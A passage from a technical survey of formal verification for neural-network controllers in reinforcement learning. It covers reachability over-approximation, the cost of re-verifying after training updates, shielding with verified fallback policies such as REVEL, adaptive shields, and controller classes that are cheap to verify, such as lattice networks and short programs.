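Even on a single branch, the computed set can grow much larger than the true one, because a box fits most sets badly. Suppose the state has two coordinates, the starting set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the loop rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step. After one step, the true set is a square standing on its corner, which reaches √2 ≈ 1.41 along each axis. The smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long as before. The verifier next rotates this whole box, including the corners that no real state can occupy, and encloses the result in a new box. After ten steps, the box's sides are 32 times as long as at the start, even though the true set has turned through 450 degrees and is exactly the original square again.

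The same thing can happen when the loop is stable. If each step also shrinks the state by 10 percent, every trajectory converges to zero, and after ten steps the true set is about a third of its original size. The box still grows by 27 percent per step and ends up 11 times its original size.

Errors within each step also accumulate. For the plant with next state x + a + w and the controller a = −0.5x, adding the ranges of x, a and w as if they were independent turned [−0.8, 0.8] into [−1.3, 1.3] after one step. If the verifier keeps doing this, the range grows to ±2.05 after two steps and about ±57.5 after ten, while the true range shrinks to about ±0.2.

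Splitting the starting set into pieces helps, but the number of pieces needed rises quickly with the number of steps. To prove that neither coordinate exceeds 1.1 in absolute value after ten steps of the pure rotation, we need 310 pieces along each side, or 96,100 in total, because each small square becomes 32 times as wide. After 20 steps, each square becomes 1,024 times as wide, and the same proof needs about 105 million pieces.

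A verifier can also use shapes that fit better than boxes, or treat several steps as one. Two rotations of 45 degrees make a quarter turn, which maps the square onto itself, so enclosing the set only after every second step removes the error. But with a neural controller, treating several steps as one means analyzing a deeper network. Clavière and colleagues instead improve precision by dividing each second into shorter intervals. Each interval gets its own box, which contains fewer unreachable states than one box for the whole second, but computing the extra boxes takes more calculations.

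### Why an update voids the old proof

During training, an update usually changes every weight in the controller network. A proof by bound propagation consists of inequalities such as "this unit's input lies between −0.3 and 1.2". The verifier calculates these from the weights, so they describe only the network before the update. The new controller can also steer the plant into states that the old one never reached, and the verifier has computed no bounds for those states.

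It is hard to guarantee that a small update barely changes a network's output, as a rough calculation shows. Consider a network with two inputs between −1 and 1, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output. Suppose that every hidden unit's output stays between 0 and 1, that no weight was larger than 0.5 in size before the update, and that the update changes each weight by at most 0.001 and leaves the biases alone. The first layer's values then change by at most 0.002. Each unit in the second layer adds up 64 such changes, along with the changes to its own weights, so its value can change by up to 0.128. By the same calculation, the output can change by up to 4.16. The actual change is almost certainly far smaller, because it is unlikely that all of these changes push the output in the same direction. But a worst-case proof has to rule that possibility out, which requires another analysis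 of the network.

An inductive invariant makes repeated verification somewhat easier because the verifier can keep the same set of states and recheck only that the new controller never leaves it. That check still involves the whole network, and if it fails, the verifier has to look for a different invariant. Incremental verification aims to reuse work from an earlier proof. Anderson and colleagues named it as a direction for future work in 2020.

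### What repeated checks cost

Measurements from 2018 to 2023 show how much computation a single check took before today's faster verifiers. In the Mountain Car benchmark, a car with a weak engine has to back up one hill to gain enough speed to climb another. Ivanov and colleagues trained a controller with two hidden layers of 16 units and tried to prove that it would reach the top with a reward of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

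The sigmoid function satisfies a simple differential equation, σ′ = σ(1 − σ), so their method rewrites the network as differential equations and combines it with the plant in a single system. They pass this system to Flow\*, an existing reachability tool. The controller acts very differently from different starting positions, which causes large approximation errors, so they divided the range of starting positions into 13 intervals. They obtained proofs for 12 of them, which took 465 to 1,424 seconds each and about three hours in total. For a simulated quadrotor, 16 such proofs took about seven and a half hours in total.

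A 2023 measurement used the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with two state variables. Verisig and another tool, ReachNN\*, each took more than 100 seconds to compute the reachable set for a small two-layer controller over 120 steps, starting from a square with sides of only 0.02.

None of Anderson and colleagues' verification attempts succeeded within half an hour, so that figure doesn't indicate how long a proof would have taken. They concluded that verifying neural networks inside a learning loop was "computationally infeasible".

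Multiplying these times by 1,000 updates gives a rough idea of the cost of checking every controller in a training run:

| Time per check | Time for 1,000 checks |
|---|---|
| 100 seconds | about 28 hours |
| 30 minutes | about three weeks |
| 3 hours | about four months |

For comparison, the network updates in a REVEL training run took between 16 and 73 minutes in total, depending on the benchmark. The number 1,000 is only an illustration. An algorithm that updates the network after every simulated step may make a million updates, and a million checks of 100 seconds each would take more than three years. Running checks in parallel shortens the wait when they are independent, as with the separate starting intervals for Mountain Car. It helps less across updates if each new controller must pass its check before collecting data for the next update.

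One could also check only every hundredth controller. At 100 seconds per check, 1,000 updates would need about 17 minutes of verification. But the 99 controllers between checks would have no guarantee, so a physical machine could not safely run them.

These budgets assume that each check ends with a verdict. If a check runs out of time, or fails because the over-approximation is too loose, it's still unknown whether the new controller is safe. Accepting the update gives up the guarantee, while rejecting it may discard a safe improvement, and if that happens repeatedly, training stops making progress. A longer time limit may help with a slow proof, but not with a method whose bounds stay too loose however long it runs.

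An inconclusive check also gives little guidance on how to change the weights. Training can focus on a genuine counterexample, but an overlap between a box and the unsafe region may be spurious. In the Mountain Car experiment, Verisig could not prove the property for starting positions between −0.6 and −0.59. Ivanov and colleagues found that this failure was genuine, because a car starting at −0.6 earned a reward of only 88. They suggested retraining with more starts from that interval.

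## Guarding an unverified network with a simple verified policy

A proof that the closed loop is safe need not cover the network, which training keeps changing. The proof needs a simple fallback policy g and an inductive invariant φ that g never leaves. At every step, a safety monitor uses the worst-case model to compute every state that could follow the network's proposed action. If all of these states lie in φ, the plant carries out that action. Otherwise, it carries out g's action. Either way, the next state lies in φ. Since φ contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, the loop stays safe forever. Researchers call the fallback policy a shield and the arrangement shielding, although some also use "shield" for the monitor.

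This proof doesn't depend on the network's weights, so it holds even if they are random or have been tampered with, and nobody has to repeat it when training updates them. The hardness results for neural networks don't apply here, because they concern what a network does on every input in a region, while the monitor checks only the one action the network has just proposed. Checking that action takes no more work for a network with a million weights than for one with ten.

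In the one-dimensional example, the next state is x + a + w, the disturbance w is at most 0.1 in size, and the fallback a = −0.5x has the invariant [−0.8, 0.8]. An action therefore passes the check only if |x + a| is at most 0.7. When x = 0.6 and the network proposes a = 0.3, x + a is 0.9, so the monitor rejects the action and uses the fallback's action of −0.3, which brings the state into [0.2, 0.4]. If the network instead proposes a = 0.05, x + a is 0.65, and the monitor accepts the action even though it pushes the state away from zero and the fallback would push it toward zero. The network can act differently from the fallback as long as it keeps the state where the fallback can still take over.

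### Shields computed before training

When a finite model captures everything relevant to safety, a computer can construct the monitor and the fallback. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They start from a coarse model that allows everything the real plant can do, and turn it into a game. In each round, the environment picks any observation the model allows, and the controller picks an action. A standard algorithm finds the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The monitor then accepts the actions certain to keep the system in this region.

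One example is a hot water tank that holds 100 liters. Up to 1 liter flows out per second, and 1 to 2 liters flow in per second while the inlet valve is open. The tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and after each switch the valve must keep its position for at least three seconds. If the valve opens at 93 liters and nothing flows out, the level can reach 99 liters before the valve may close again. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 liters. The game for this tank has 602 states, and constructing the shield took less than a second. The learner's task was to save heating energy, but the safety model did not need to include the heater.

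The shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Replacing unsafe choices also works with a network that was already trained without a shield.

Alshiekh and colleagues tried shielding on a simulated car steered by a network with three hidden layers, which learned to drive around a block. The shield took two seconds to compute, and its only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. The car never crashed with the shield and learned faster than it did without one, when it still crashed at the end of training.

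Plants that obey differential equations need a different kind of proof. Fulton and Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. An engineer uses it to prove that a controller with several permitted actions is safe for all time. ModelPlex then converts the proved model into arithmetic formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly at every step.

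Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate such a formula with a train that has to stop before a point e on the track. The train is at position x with speed v. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and it makes a new decision at least every T seconds. Accelerating is safe if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e.

The first three terms give the train's position after T seconds of acceleration, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 meters per second, with A and B both 1 meter per second squared and T = 1 second, the train may accelerate only if at least 241 meters of track remain.

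ModelPlex produces two monitors. The controller monitor checks a condition like this one before each action, and the model monitor checks afterwards whether the plant moved as the model predicted. In the one-dimensional example, an action of −0.3 at x = 0.6 should lead to a state between 0.2 and 0.4. If the state is 0.5 instead, the model is wrong and the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer's algorithm then lifts the restriction on actions until the observations fit the model again, because a wrong model can't be used to determine which actions are safe.

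The algorithm was tested on a simulated cruise control, in which one car follows another. After 100,000 training steps, each learned policy was run from 12,848 starting states. The policy trained without the monitors crashed in 10,492 runs. The shielded policy never crashed, but in 12,375 runs, about 96 percent, it fell so far behind that it lost the lead car. The monitor permits this because falling behind is safe. The shield probably didn't cause the poor driving, since the policy trained without it kept a steady distance in only 72 runs, compared with 473 for the shielded policy.

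### How a fixed shield can hold back learning

A monitor permits only actions that keep the system within its invariant. In the finite games of Alshiekh and colleagues, the winning region is the largest invariant, and they prove that their shield forbids only actions that could endanger safety under the model. For continuous plants, the largest invariant is usually too hard to compute, so engineers write a fallback policy and use whatever invariant they can prove for it.

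The quality of the fallback limits what the network may do. Suppose the train's fallback brakes at only 0.5 meters per second squared. It needs 400 meters to stop the train from 20 meters per second, so the monitor won't allow that speed any closer to the end point. If the train can brake twice as hard as the fallback does, a network could learn to stop safely within 200 meters. The monitor would still reject this behavior, because the fallback couldn't stop the train in that distance.

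Anderson and colleagues describe such monitors as "blind to the internal state of the learner". The monitor compares the network's actions with an invariant fixed before training began, however good the network becomes. Similarly, Mitsch writes in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that existing shielding methods confine the learner to options that engineers have already worked out and verified.

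### REVEL's combined policy

REVEL, the algorithm of Anderson and colleagues, replaces the fallback and the invariant several times during training. At any moment, its policy consists of a network f, a shield g and an invariant φ for g. If P#(s, a) is the set of all next states that the worst-case model allows after action a in state s, the combined policy is

h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and g(s) otherwise.

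The policy follows the network if all worst-case next states lie in the invariant, and otherwise follows the shield. Training begins with a shield g₀ that an engineer wrote by hand and proved safe. The algorithm then repeats three steps, called lift, update and project.

Lifting trains a new network to imitate the shield, g, using DAgger, which runs the learner, records what the teacher would have done in each state the learner visited, and trains the learner on those actions. The combined policy therefore starts out behaving much like the shield. Poor imitation reduces performance but not safety, because the monitor still checks the network's actions.

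The update step is ordinary reinforcement learning and runs no verifier. It changes the network's weights to lower the cost but does not change g or φ, so the proof remains valid through any number of updates.

Projection then looks for a new shield that a verifier can prove safe and that behaves as much like the improved combined policy as possible. This produces a new g with its own φ, and the cycle repeats. Mathematicians call this pattern mirror descent. Each round takes an unconstrained step in a large space, then returns to a smaller, constrained set.

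In the train example, the weak fallback still lets the network try hard braking more than 400 meters from the end point. If hard braking improves performance, projection copies it into the next shield. The new shield can stop the train within 200 meters, so its invariant contains states much closer to the end point, which the network can now use.

The new invariant φ must by definition contain all the starting states, but it need not contain the state the plant is in when the new shield is ready. The safe time to switch shields is therefore between episodes, when the plant returns to a starting state.

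### Proving a whole box of policies safe

REVEL does all of its verification in the projection step, so the shields have to be easy to verify. Anderson and colleagues chose piecewise linear policies, which divide the state space into regions with straight cuts and make the action a linear function of the state within each region. For example, a one-dimensional shield might use a = −0.9x for positive x and a = −0.3x for negative x. With m state variables and n action variables, the policy for each region is a table of n × m numbers.

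Projection refines the current shield. It picks a region, cuts it in two, and fits a new linear policy to the combined policy's behavior in each half. If the refined shield imitates the combined policy more closely than the best shield so far, the algorithm keeps it. After a number of attempts, it computes an invariant for the best shield it has found.

Fitting the linear policy is the difficult part, because an ordinary gradient step could make a safe policy unsafe. Before each gradient step, REVEL therefore proves that every policy in a box of parameter values is safe. It starts with a box around the current parameters that is larger than the next step. It searches the box for unsafe policies, trims the box to exclude them, and repeats until a verifier can prove that all the remaining policies are safe. The verifier uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead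 of single values. REVEL then takes the gradient step. If the step lands outside the box, REVEL moves each parameter back to the nearest value inside. It then builds a new box around the new parameters.

The policy a = −kx has a single parameter, so its box is an interval. For simplicity, we keep the invariant fixed at [−0.8, 0.8]. Suppose k is 0.2 and the first box is [0.05, 0.35]. The next state is (1 − k)x + w, and 1 − k lies between 0.65 and 0.95. The next state can therefore reach 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.86, and the proof fails. The algorithm then trims the box to [0.15, 0.35]. The next state reaches at most 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.78, so this one calculation proves infinitely many policies safe. If the gradient step moves k to 0.12, the algorithm moves it back to 0.15. The next box can extend down to 0.125, the lowest value for which [−0.8, 0.8] is an invariant, so k can move a little further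 in the next step.

Anderson and colleagues point out that finding every safe linear policy in advance would be intractable in general. Their boxes cover only a thin strip of policies along the path that gradient descent takes. If a box is at least as large as the gradient step, the safety requirement doesn't slow the fitting.

### The regret bound

Anderson and colleagues also prove a bound on how well the shields perform. Let J(g) be the expected total cost of a policy g, with later costs counting less, and let g\* be the best policy in the class of shields. After T rounds that produce the shields g₁ to g_T,

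E[(1/T) Σᵢ J(gᵢ)] − J(g\*) = O(σ√(1/T + ε) + β + L_J ζ).

The left side is the expected regret, which is how much higher the shields' cost is on average than the best shield's. On the right, σ² limits the variance of the gradient estimates, ε limits the projection error, and β limits the bias from sampling. L_J describes how quickly the gradient of the cost can change, and ζ is an upper limit on the probability that the shield acts in place of the network. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. More training rounds shrink only the 1/T, so the other errors remain.

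The term with ζ reflects the information lost when the shield acts. Each update estimates how small changes in the network's weights would have changed the cost. When the shield chooses the action, a small change in the weights would normally not have changed that action, so the time step adds nothing to the estimate. If the shield acts in 2 percent of time steps, the network still learns from the other 98 percent. If it acts in 60 percent, the estimate leaves out most of the data and may point in the wrong direction.

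The published proof of this term contains a slip. Its last line drops a constant that appears in an earlier line, but that constant does not depend on ζ and would remain even if the shield never acted. A more direct argument still bounds the error in proportion to ζ. Anderson and colleagues' assumptions imply that no single step contributes more than a fixed amount M to the gradient, so leaving out a share of at most ζ of the steps shifts the average by at most Mζ.

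The bound also depends on strong assumptions, such as a cost that is convex over the whole space of policies, which there is little reason to expect for a nonlinear plant. And it applies to the shields, whereas REVEL's final output is the combined policy. If the assumptions fail, REVEL may learn badly, but it remains safe because the monitor works as before.

### Results on ten control problems

Anderson and colleagues tested REVEL on ten simulated problems, including Mountain Car, a pendulum, a cruise control, four driving tasks with a speed limit, two robots that must avoid an obstacle, and a car that must drive a loop around an obstacle. Each run lasted 100,000 to 400,000 steps, and REVEL computed five new shields at even intervals. The safety properties required only that no trajectory starting in φ violate them within a fixed number of steps, which is weaker than the guarantee for all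 time that a true inductive invariant gives.

The experiments compared REVEL with three alternatives. DDPG (Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients) is a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, and it received a penalty for each safety violation. CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) treats safety as a limit on a separate cost. The third was REVEL with a static shield, which kept the hand-written g₀ throughout.

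REVEL's final cost was as good as or better than DDPG's on seven of the ten problems, and only slightly worse on two. It did better than CPO on four and slightly worse on two. The guarantee therefore reduced performance only a little. REVEL also beat the static shield on four problems, by a wide margin on Mountain Car and on the one-dimensional driving task with noise.

Updating the shield can change how the learned policy behaves. In one obstacle task, the path of the policy with the static shield bent visibly where the shield intervened, while REVEL's path was smooth. In the cruise control task, the policy with the static shield was the first to slow down behind the lead car. REVEL closed the gap faster and braked later, but still avoided a crash. DDPG and CPO braked too late and hit the lead car.

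The next table gives the average number of safety violations per run for DDPG and CPO, and the time REVEL spent on training the network and on computing shields.

| Problem | DDPG violations | CPO violations | REVEL: network updates | REVEL: shield updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 0 | 3.6 | 32 min | 89 min |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 16 min | 157 min |
| Road, 2D | 113.4 | 70.8 | 17 min | 325 min |
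| Noisy road | 1,130.4 | 8,526.4 | 16 min | 213 min |
| Noisy road, 2D | 107.4 | 0 | 16 min | 425 min |
| Obstacle to the side | 12.4 | 1.0 | 72 min | 464 min |
| Obstacle in the way | 96 | 118.6 | 73 min | 361 min |
| Pendulum | 92.4 | 9,906 | 22 min | 2 min |
| Cruise control | 4 | 673 | 18 min | 1 min |
| Car racing | 4,956.2 | 22.4 | 73 min | 265 min |

DDPG and CPO each violated the safety property on eight of the ten problems, and neither was consistently safer than the other. CPO had no violations on the noisy two-dimensional road, but it had thousands on the pendulum, although it was designed with safety in mind. The comparison with REVEL is uneven because REVEL started with a worst-case model and a safe policy, while the other two had to discover unsafe states by entering them.

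Verification was still the slowest part of training, even though the shields were simple. On the pendulum and the cruise control, the safety properties were easy to prove, and the shields took only a minute or two. On the other eight problems, computing shields took 87 percent of the training time on average. For the noisy two-dimensional road, each of the five new shields took about 85 minutes. Computing a shield is slow because a single projection requires many proofs. Each attempt to refine the shield fits two linear policies, each fit takes many gradient steps, and each step needs a new box with a proof that covers every policy in it.

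Still, the number of proofs no longer depends on how often the network changes. The network can go through thousands of updates between two shields without any verification. REVEL would not be possible otherwise, because verifiers of the time could not handle any of these networks within half an hour. A static shield needs no verification during training, which saves those hours. REVEL's extra computation brought no clear benefit on the six problems where it did not beat the static shield.

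### Hand-built models and first shields

The first objection to this approach is that its guarantee depends on a hand-built model. For each of the ten problems, Anderson and colleagues wrote a piecewise linear worst-case model from the physics, and bounded sines and cosines above and below with straight lines. If the real plant can do something that the model leaves out, the monitor may accept a dangerous action. For example, if gusts in the one-dimensional example can reach 0.15 instead of 0.1, the monitor still accepts a = 0.1 at x = 0.6, because x + a is 0.7, but the next state can be 0.85, which is outside the invariant. An overly cautious model makes the monitor reject many harmless actions. If the engineer allows for gusts of up to 0.3, the monitor accepts an action only if |x + a| is at most 0.5.

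Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the main downside of shielding is that it needs a model, but argue that this is unavoidable. If the set of safe actions depends on the state of the environment, a learner without any model cannot know which actions are safe before trying them. Verifying the network itself would not avoid the problem, because a proof about the closed loop also needs a worst-case model.

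*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that reduces shielding to three steps in an ordinary Python training script. The software computes the shield once, before training. In a grid world with lava, the shielded learner earned high rewards early and committed few violations, while the unshielded learner reached a reasonable reward but violated the safety rule throughout training. The shielded learner still committed some violations because the shields in this experiment limit risk to a chosen threshold.

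The monitor also needs the state of the plant as input. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) lists perception among the assumptions on which a shield's guarantee depends. Alshiekh and colleagues, for example, trained a network to play the submarine video game *Seaquest* from images of the screen. The shield had to make the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and it read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator's memory. A real submarine would have to rely on sensors, which can be wrong. A guard around a network that steers by camera is therefore only as reliable as the separate measurements that the monitor uses.

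REVEL also needs a safe first shield, so shielding cannot begin until someone has written and verified a fallback. This is easy for a train, which can brake. It is harder for a walking robot in the middle of a step, because even a crude fallback has to solve much of the balancing problem that the network is supposed to learn.

### Learning when the shield intervenes

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to train the network when the shield overrules it. The learning algorithm can assign a penalty to the action the network proposed, or it can assign that action the reward earned by the shield's replacement. With the second option, the final policy may include unsafe proposals, since the shield replaces them with safe actions and the network receives no penalty. Even penalties don't guarantee that the network will stop proposing unsafe actions. The shield therefore has to stay in place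 after training, and the network alone never becomes a verified controller.

The choice also affects performance. In one grid-world experiment, a robot had to visit two regions while another robot circled between them. The learner found the best path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions, the shield executed the first safe one, and there was no penalty for the rejected ones. The versions with penalties or with a single proposed action settled on worse paths.

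Even so, the shielded learners in their experiments did at least as well as the unshielded ones in all four domains, and usually learned faster. A likely reason is that they didn't have to crash to learn to avoid crashes. Losing learning signal becomes a serious problem mainly when the shield acts often, as the ζ in REVEL's regret bound suggests.

Mitsch proposes making interventions rarer by including the monitor in the reward. The monitor returns a safety margin instead of a yes or no, and the margin is negative if the action would lead to a violation unless the fallback steps in. In the one-dimensional example, a natural margin is 0.7 − |x + a|. At x = 0.6, the action 0.3 has a margin of −0.2, and the action 0.05 has a margin of 0.05. The network then learns how close each proposal came to the limit, without the plant having to cross it. The margin only influences learning, so the guarantee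 still comes from the monitor.

### Shields that adapt to new measurements

In 2020, Anderson and colleagues identified REVEL's fixed worst-case model as a limitation. Several shields from 2025 and 2026 address this by updating the model, and the monitor along with it, as data comes in.

Feng and colleagues do this without running a verifier during training. In a variant of their train example, the actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the acceleration the controller commands and θ and φ are unknown. Before training, an expert proves once that the monitor is safe for any correct lower bound on θ and upper bound on φ. During operation, the program estimates these bounds from noisy measurements and inserts them into the proved formula. Suppose full braking means u = −1 and φ is zero. If θ is known only to be at least 0.5, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.5, and the monitor must allow 400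 meters to stop from 20 meters per second. Once measurements show that θ is at least 0.9, the required distance falls to 222 meters.

The proof requires that better bounds only enlarge the invariant. Otherwise, a new measurement could reclassify the train's current state as unsafe. Measurements can also be misleading, so the train is guaranteed to stay safe only with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the allowed risk. Each new estimate uses up part of ε, and when none is left, the bounds stop improving. If every episode has its own ε, the risks add up. With ε set to one in a million, the chance of any violation in 10,000 episodes is at most 1 percent.

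This method avoids the hours that REVEL spends on new shields, but it needs an expert to write the formula with its unknown quantities and carry out the proof. Feng and colleagues' monitor also improves as the program learns about the plant, whereas REVEL's improves as the network finds better ways to control the plant.

Other recent shields learn their model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a model that includes the uncertainty of the data, because errors in a single best estimate would undermine the guarantee. Its shield permits exactly the policies that are safe under this model, so the restrictions loosen as the model improves. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) enlarges the safe set during learning, using one part of the data to propose a larger set and a separate part to certify it. Like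 REVEL, it needs an initial shield.

To learn the model, the learner has to try actions and see what they do. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it must sometimes explore beyond the actions that the current shield allows, so more exploration means less safety. *RECREG* (2026) has a mode that uses no model and directly estimates how dangerous each situation is. In experiments with deep networks, this mode reliably reduced violations, which is useful but much weaker than a proof that there will be none.

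All of these methods replace the worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one or with fewer violations in practice. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) consider any probabilistic guarantee insufficient for safety-critical uses. They alternate between verifying a policy and retraining it on the possible violations that the verifier finds, aiming to end with a proof. But their proofs assume that the plant's equations are correct. If a train's brakes are known only through noisy measurements, a worst-case limit on the braking rate is only probably true, and a proof that relies on it is no more certain than the limit.

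## Restricting the controller to a class that is cheap to verify

A controller that a verifier can check directly does not need a safety monitor. REVEL's piecewise linear shields are easy to check, but they serve only as backups for an unrestricted network. If the simple function is itself the controller, the proof covers every action the plant receives.

The argument for this approach is that the same function can be easy or hard to verify, depending on how it is written. For example, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and a ten-layer network can both compute |x|. They then have the same safety properties, but the network takes far more work to verify. If training only produces controllers in a form chosen for easy verification, each new one should be quick to check.

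### Enumerating the regions of a shallow network

The NP-hardness proof for one hidden layer uses networks with many inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) proved in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that if the number of inputs is fixed, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of units.

With two inputs, the lines on which the units switch divide the input plane into regions. With more inputs, the lines become planes or hyperplanes. The network is linear within each region, so one linear program finds the largest value of an output there. The verifier solves one such program for each output constraint in each region.

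First, it has to find the regions without trying all 2ᴺ activation patterns of the N units. The algorithm starts in one region and uses linear programs to find which hyperplanes border it. It then crosses each border into the neighboring region and continues from there, following a rule that prevents it from visiting a region twice.

The same method can check an inductive invariant if the plant is linear. On each region the controller is linear, so the next state is a linear function of the current state, and linear programming can show whether the next state crosses any side of the candidate set.

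The word "polynomial" hides a strong dependence on the number of inputs, n. The running time contains the factor Nⁿ⁺², so doubling the number of units multiplies this factor by 16 for two inputs and by 16,384 for twelve. For 64 hidden units, the largest possible number of regions is:

| Inputs | Regions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2,081 |
| 6 | about 83 million |
| 12 | about 4.2 trillion |

### Two-level lattice networks

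Ferlez and Shoukry also proved a polynomial bound for a type of deep network, the two-level lattice network. It computes

a = maxⱼ minᵢ ℓᵢ(x),

where ℓ₁ to ℓ_N are linear functions (constants included). The functions are arranged in M groups. The network takes the smallest value in each group and outputs the largest of these minima. ReLU units can do this because max(p, q) = q + ReLU(p − q) and min(p, q) = p − ReLU(p − q).

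For example, the controller a = max(min(−0.5x, 0.3), −0.3) acts like a = −0.5x but limits the action to 0.3 in either direction. It has three linear functions in two groups. Its output can only switch from one linear function to another where the two are equal, which happens here at x = −0.6 and x = 0.6. On the plant with next state x + a + w, the interval [−0.8, 0.8] is an invariant if x + a stays within [−0.7, 0.7]. Three calculations prove this:

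- For x between −0.8 and −0.6, a is 0.3, so x + a lies in [−0.5, −0.3].
- For x between −0.6 and 0.6, a is −0.5x, so x + a lies in [−0.3, 0.3].
- For x between 0.6 and 0.8, a is −0.3, so x + a lies in [0.3, 0.5].

N linear functions have N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair contributes one hyperplane. In each region between these hyperplanes, the order of the N values is fixed, so the verifier can look up which function determines the output. Since there are about N² hyperplanes instead of the N for a shallow network, the running time has a larger exponent and contains the factor M · N²ⁿ⁺³.

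Ferlez and Shoukry tested the algorithm on random lattice networks with two inputs and up to 64 linear functions, and the running time grew polynomially, as the theorem predicts. They also checked whether randomly chosen sets were invariant for random linear plants. None were, so the program usually found a counterexample early and stopped. These experiments give little evidence of how long a successful proof of invariance takes.

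### Faster bounds and several time steps

A verifier can avoid most of this enumeration if it only needs to check an upper and a lower limit on each output. *Fast BATLLNN* (Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry, 2021) uses the fact that the largest of several minima exceeds a limit b only if every function in at least one group exceeds b. A linear program can test this for one group, so M linear programs can check the upper limit without listing any regions. In the example above, the action can't exceed 0.3 because the first group contains the constant 0.3 and the second contains only −0.3.

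The lower limit is harder to check. The output falls below it only if every group contains at least one function below the limit. If each group has two functions, there are 2ᴹ ways to pick one from each, much like choosing a true term in every clause of a 3SAT formula. Instead of trying them all, the verifier enumerates the regions formed by the N hyperplanes where a function equals the limit. This cuts the main exponent from 2n to n, but the time still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

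Ferlez and colleagues report that their tool was 400 to 1,900 times as fast as leading general verifiers on the same lattice networks. The comparison shows how much time a verifier saves by using the lattice structure, but it doesn't include ordinary networks trained for the same task as a lattice controller.

*Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) applies this tool to closed loops with linear plants. The algorithm, L-TLLBox, bounds the controller's action on a box of states. If the range of actions is narrow enough, it computes a box for the next state. Otherwise it halves every side of the box and repeats the process on each smaller box.

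The test set contained 40 lattice networks with two inputs, each paired with a random plant, and the task was to bound the state over three steps. L-TLLBox completed all 40. NNV, a general tool, completed only 11 within the four-day limit per problem. On those 11, L-TLLBox was 32 to 5,392 times as fast. Its final boxes had 0.08 to 1.42 times the area of NNV's, so its bounds were sometimes looser.

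A polynomial bound for one step doesn't extend to an unlimited number of steps. The function that cuts off values at −1 and 1 is a lattice network, max(min(x, 1), −1), and Korda proved that stability is undecidable even for linear plants with this kind of cut-off.

### What the lattice form saves and costs

The lattice form also limits how much a training update can change the controller. If each linear function changes by at most δ at a given state, any minimum or maximum of these functions also changes by at most δ. In the earlier worst-case calculation for an ordinary network, changing every weight by 0.001 could change the output by up to 4.16. Changing every slope by the same amount in a lattice network with two inputs between −1 and 1 changes the output by at most 0.002.

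An old proof can therefore remain valid after many updates. In the example with three linear functions, |x + a| never exceeds 0.5, and the invariant allows up to 0.7. Suppose each update changes every slope and every constant by at most 0.001. Since |x| is at most 0.8, the action changes by at most 0.0018 per update, so the proof holds for at least 111 updates.

Lattice networks can represent every function that a ReLU network can, so the restriction doesn't exclude any controller in principle. But they may need far more units, because each distinct linear function needs its own set of coefficients. For example, the function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. A deep network with 20 ReLU units can apply t ten times in a row, which produces a zigzag with 1,024 distinct linear pieces. An equivalent lattice network needs at least 1,024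 linear functions.

Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge this limit. Their theorem relates verification time to the size of the network, not to the complexity of the function it computes. Converting a deep network into a lattice network could therefore take as long as verifying the deep network directly. The restriction helps if some good controller has few linear pieces and training can find it in lattice form. A lattice network can also save space because it can reuse the same linear function in several separate regions.

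### Short programs trained on a verifier's output

Wang and Zhu (2023), in *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis*, train controllers that are short programs. A program is either a linear formula for the action or a chain of "if … then … else" choices between such formulas, and each condition is a linear inequality. One of their programs controls the Van der Pol oscillator:

- If 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 ≥ 0, the action is 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35.
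- Otherwise, the action is 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71.

The oscillator starts near (−0.5, 0.5) and must be within 0.05 of zero in both coordinates after 120 steps, without entering a forbidden rectangle. The second formula steers it past the rectangle, and then the first formula brings it to the target.

A sudden switch between formulas would make the controller discontinuous, so the program blends them. It gives the first formula weight σ(B) and the second 1 − σ(B), where B is the left side of the condition and σ is the sigmoid function. At (−0.5, 0.5), B is −7.89, so the second formula has a weight of 99.96 percent.

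An existing reinforcement learning algorithm learns the structure of the program and its numerical parameters. Wang and Zhu then pass the program and the plant to Flow\*, which bounds the states at and between control steps. The oscillator program always reached its target in extensive simulations, but Flow\* could not prove that it would, because the computed set of reachable states kept growing.

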